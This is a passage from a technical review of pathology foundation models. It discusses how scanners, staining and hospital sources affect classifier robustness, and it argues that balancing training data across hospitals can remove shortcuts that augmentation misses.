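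They also trained heads on breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict tumor grade and three routine markers. The AUROC stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted. If a scanner adds 0.2 to every patient's probability, the AUROC doesn't change, but a patient at 0.4 moves above a threshold of 0.5 and may receive a different treatment.

This doesn't necessarily contradict PathoROB's correlation with size. A center's signature in PathoROB combines tissue preparation, staining and scanning, while Thiringer and colleagues varied only the scanner. Training on a large collection from many laboratories that use the same few scanners could make an encoder more robust to differences in staining but little more robust to differences between scanners.

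Both studies found that models trained on images and text were relatively robust. Thiringer and colleagues attribute this to more diverse data, but the text could also be responsible. Captions usually describe the tissue but not the scanner, so an encoder can match an image to its caption without recording the scanner. But in photographs, Ramos and colleagues found that caption-trained encoders recorded compression and camera traces more strongly than self-supervised ones. The more robust models were not among the most accurate in Thiringer and colleagues' diagnostic tests.

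### Diversity of organs

In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) conclude that data diversity matters more than volume. They tested 19 encoders on 31 tasks, such as predicting mutations, with heads trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested on patients from other collections. However, they measured diversity by the organs in the pretraining data and did not consider how many hospitals the slides came from. They also measured accuracy on outside patients, which depends on much more than whether a model is robust to differences between hospitals.

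Their correlations provide little support for the conclusion. For each of three kinds of task, they correlated accuracy with the number of slides, patients and organs in the pretraining data. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant, both for tasks about tissue structure, and these were nearly the same for the number of organs (0.74) and the number of patients (0.73). In the paper's supplement, UNI has the highest diversity score of four encoders (4.03) and Prov-GigaPath the lowest (2.21), but UNI's average AUROC was 0.68 and Prov-GigaPath's was 0.69.

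Li and colleagues write that adding slides and enlarging the encoder both now bring diminishing returns. Their claim is consistent with these small differences in accuracy, but it doesn't show that more hospitals would bring larger gains.

### Adding slides from other laboratories

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the head's training data in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*. They trained heads to distinguish 14 soft tissue tumors, including sarcomas and benign growths that resemble them, using embeddings from six pathology models and a ResNet50 baseline.

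The original training set had 835 slides, all stained at one British hospital and scanned on one type of machine. Chai and colleagues tested the heads on 280 other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on the same type of machine. They then added 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set, where these made up 13 percent of the new total, and tested again. The accuracies below are averages over the 14 diagnoses before the addition:

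| Model | Same hospital | Many institutions | Significant gain on the latter from the 121 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 84.2% | Yes |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | No |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | No |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | Yes |
| CONCHv1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | Yes |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | No |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | Yes |

TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, the three models without a significant gain, had also lost the least accuracy on slides from many institutions, between 6 and 7 points, so they had less to recover. Adding the slides slightly reduced accuracy at the original hospital for UNI2-h, Path Foundation and CONCHv1.5.

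This is good evidence that a few slides from other laboratories can make a head more robust without any change to the encoder. A hospital outside the collection might benefit less, because the added slides and the test slides both came from that collection and may share laboratories. Chai and colleagues also did not test adding 121 more slides from the original hospital instead, so some of the gain could have come from having more examples, including of the two diagnoses on which the heads had done worst.

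All 835 original slides came from one hospital, so the hospital could not have predicted the diagnosis. The experiment therefore does not test whether more sources can remove a shortcut based on the hospital. The heads were trained on too narrow a range of slides, like the networks that Tellez and colleagues trained only on slides from Radboud.

Chai and colleagues also sent sections of the same 14 tumors to 30 laboratories for staining, then scanned them on three machines. In a two-dimensional plot of UNI2-h's embeddings, the patches grouped by diagnosis, and within each diagnosis by scanner, but not visibly by laboratory. A probe might still detect laboratory differences that the plot doesn't show, but the result suggests that counting hospitals alone could miss an important source of variation, the scanner.

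Akebli and Della Mea (2026) found a similar pattern in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. They trained heads on ten frozen encoders to classify breast tissue from five centers and seven scanner models, leaving out one center or one scanner at a time. Performance fell more on unseen scanners than on unseen centers. On an easier task, distinguishing cancerous from benign bowel slides, the encoders performed almost perfectly even with sources left out.

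Their breast data also show that a varied collection can still be unbalanced. At one center, the slides from one scanner model contain no patches of invasive cancer. A head trained on this dataset could learn to treat that scanner's traces as evidence against invasive cancer, even if the collection includes many other scanners.

### What balance can do that augmentation cannot

Let Y be the diagnosis, S the hospital, and Z all the traces the hospital leaves on a slide, such as its stain, blur and compression. If these traces are related to the diagnosis only through the hospital, the data-processing inequality gives

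I(Z; Y) ≤ I(S; Y).

If there are two equally common diagnoses and two equally common hospitals, and the hospital matches the diagnosis on 95 percent of slides, the right side is 0.71 bits. If every hospital has the same mix of diagnoses, it is 0. The traces then carry no information about the diagnosis, separately or combined, so a head can't improve its predictions by using them alone.

Balancing works even if nobody knows what the traces are, because it requires only a record of which hospital each slide came from. Augmentation requires someone to identify each trace and find a way to vary it, and the model can still use any trace left out as a shortcut. In Kömen and colleagues' experiment, heads trained on the balanced set did well even though the embeddings still revealed the hospital.

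Balancing the data also requires a record of the right source. Suppose two hospitals each contribute equal numbers of cancerous and benign slides, but both scan urgent cases on a newer machine. If urgent cases are more often cancerous, the scanner still predicts the diagnosis. The laboratory would have to balance the diagnoses for each scanner as well, and each additional factor increases the number of combinations it has to fill with slides. De Jong and colleagues could not fill all 25 combinations of five cancers and five institutions.

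An even spread in the test data gives no such protection and can hide a shortcut. Neidlinger and colleagues found pen marks on 90 percent of the slides they sampled from one German collection, and maps of the areas that influenced the predictions sometimes highlighted the marks. They considered the marks harmless because they were equally common in all classes, but the heads had been trained on other slides. If a head adds the same amount to the score of every marked slide, and 90 percent of the test slides in each class are marked, the order of the scores and the AUROC hardly change. The same head could make many errors at a hospital where pathologists mark only suspicious slides.

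Even perfectly balanced training data may not make a head ignore the hospital, because the hospital can help it interpret other features. Suppose benign nuclei have a darkness of 0.5 and malignant ones 0.6 at hospital A, while hospital B stains more heavily, giving 0.7 and 0.8. Both hospitals have equal numbers of each, so the hospital alone doesn't predict the diagnosis. But a head that can recognize hospital B, for example by the blur of its scanner, can subtract 0.2 from the darkness of B's slides and call everything above 0.55 malignant. This rule classifies every nucleus correctly at both hospitals. At a new hospital with B's scanner and A's stain, it turns 0.5 and 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.4, and calls every malignant nucleus benign. Adding training slides from hospitals with other combinations of scanner and stain could prevent this error, and so could augmentation that varies blur and stain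 independently.
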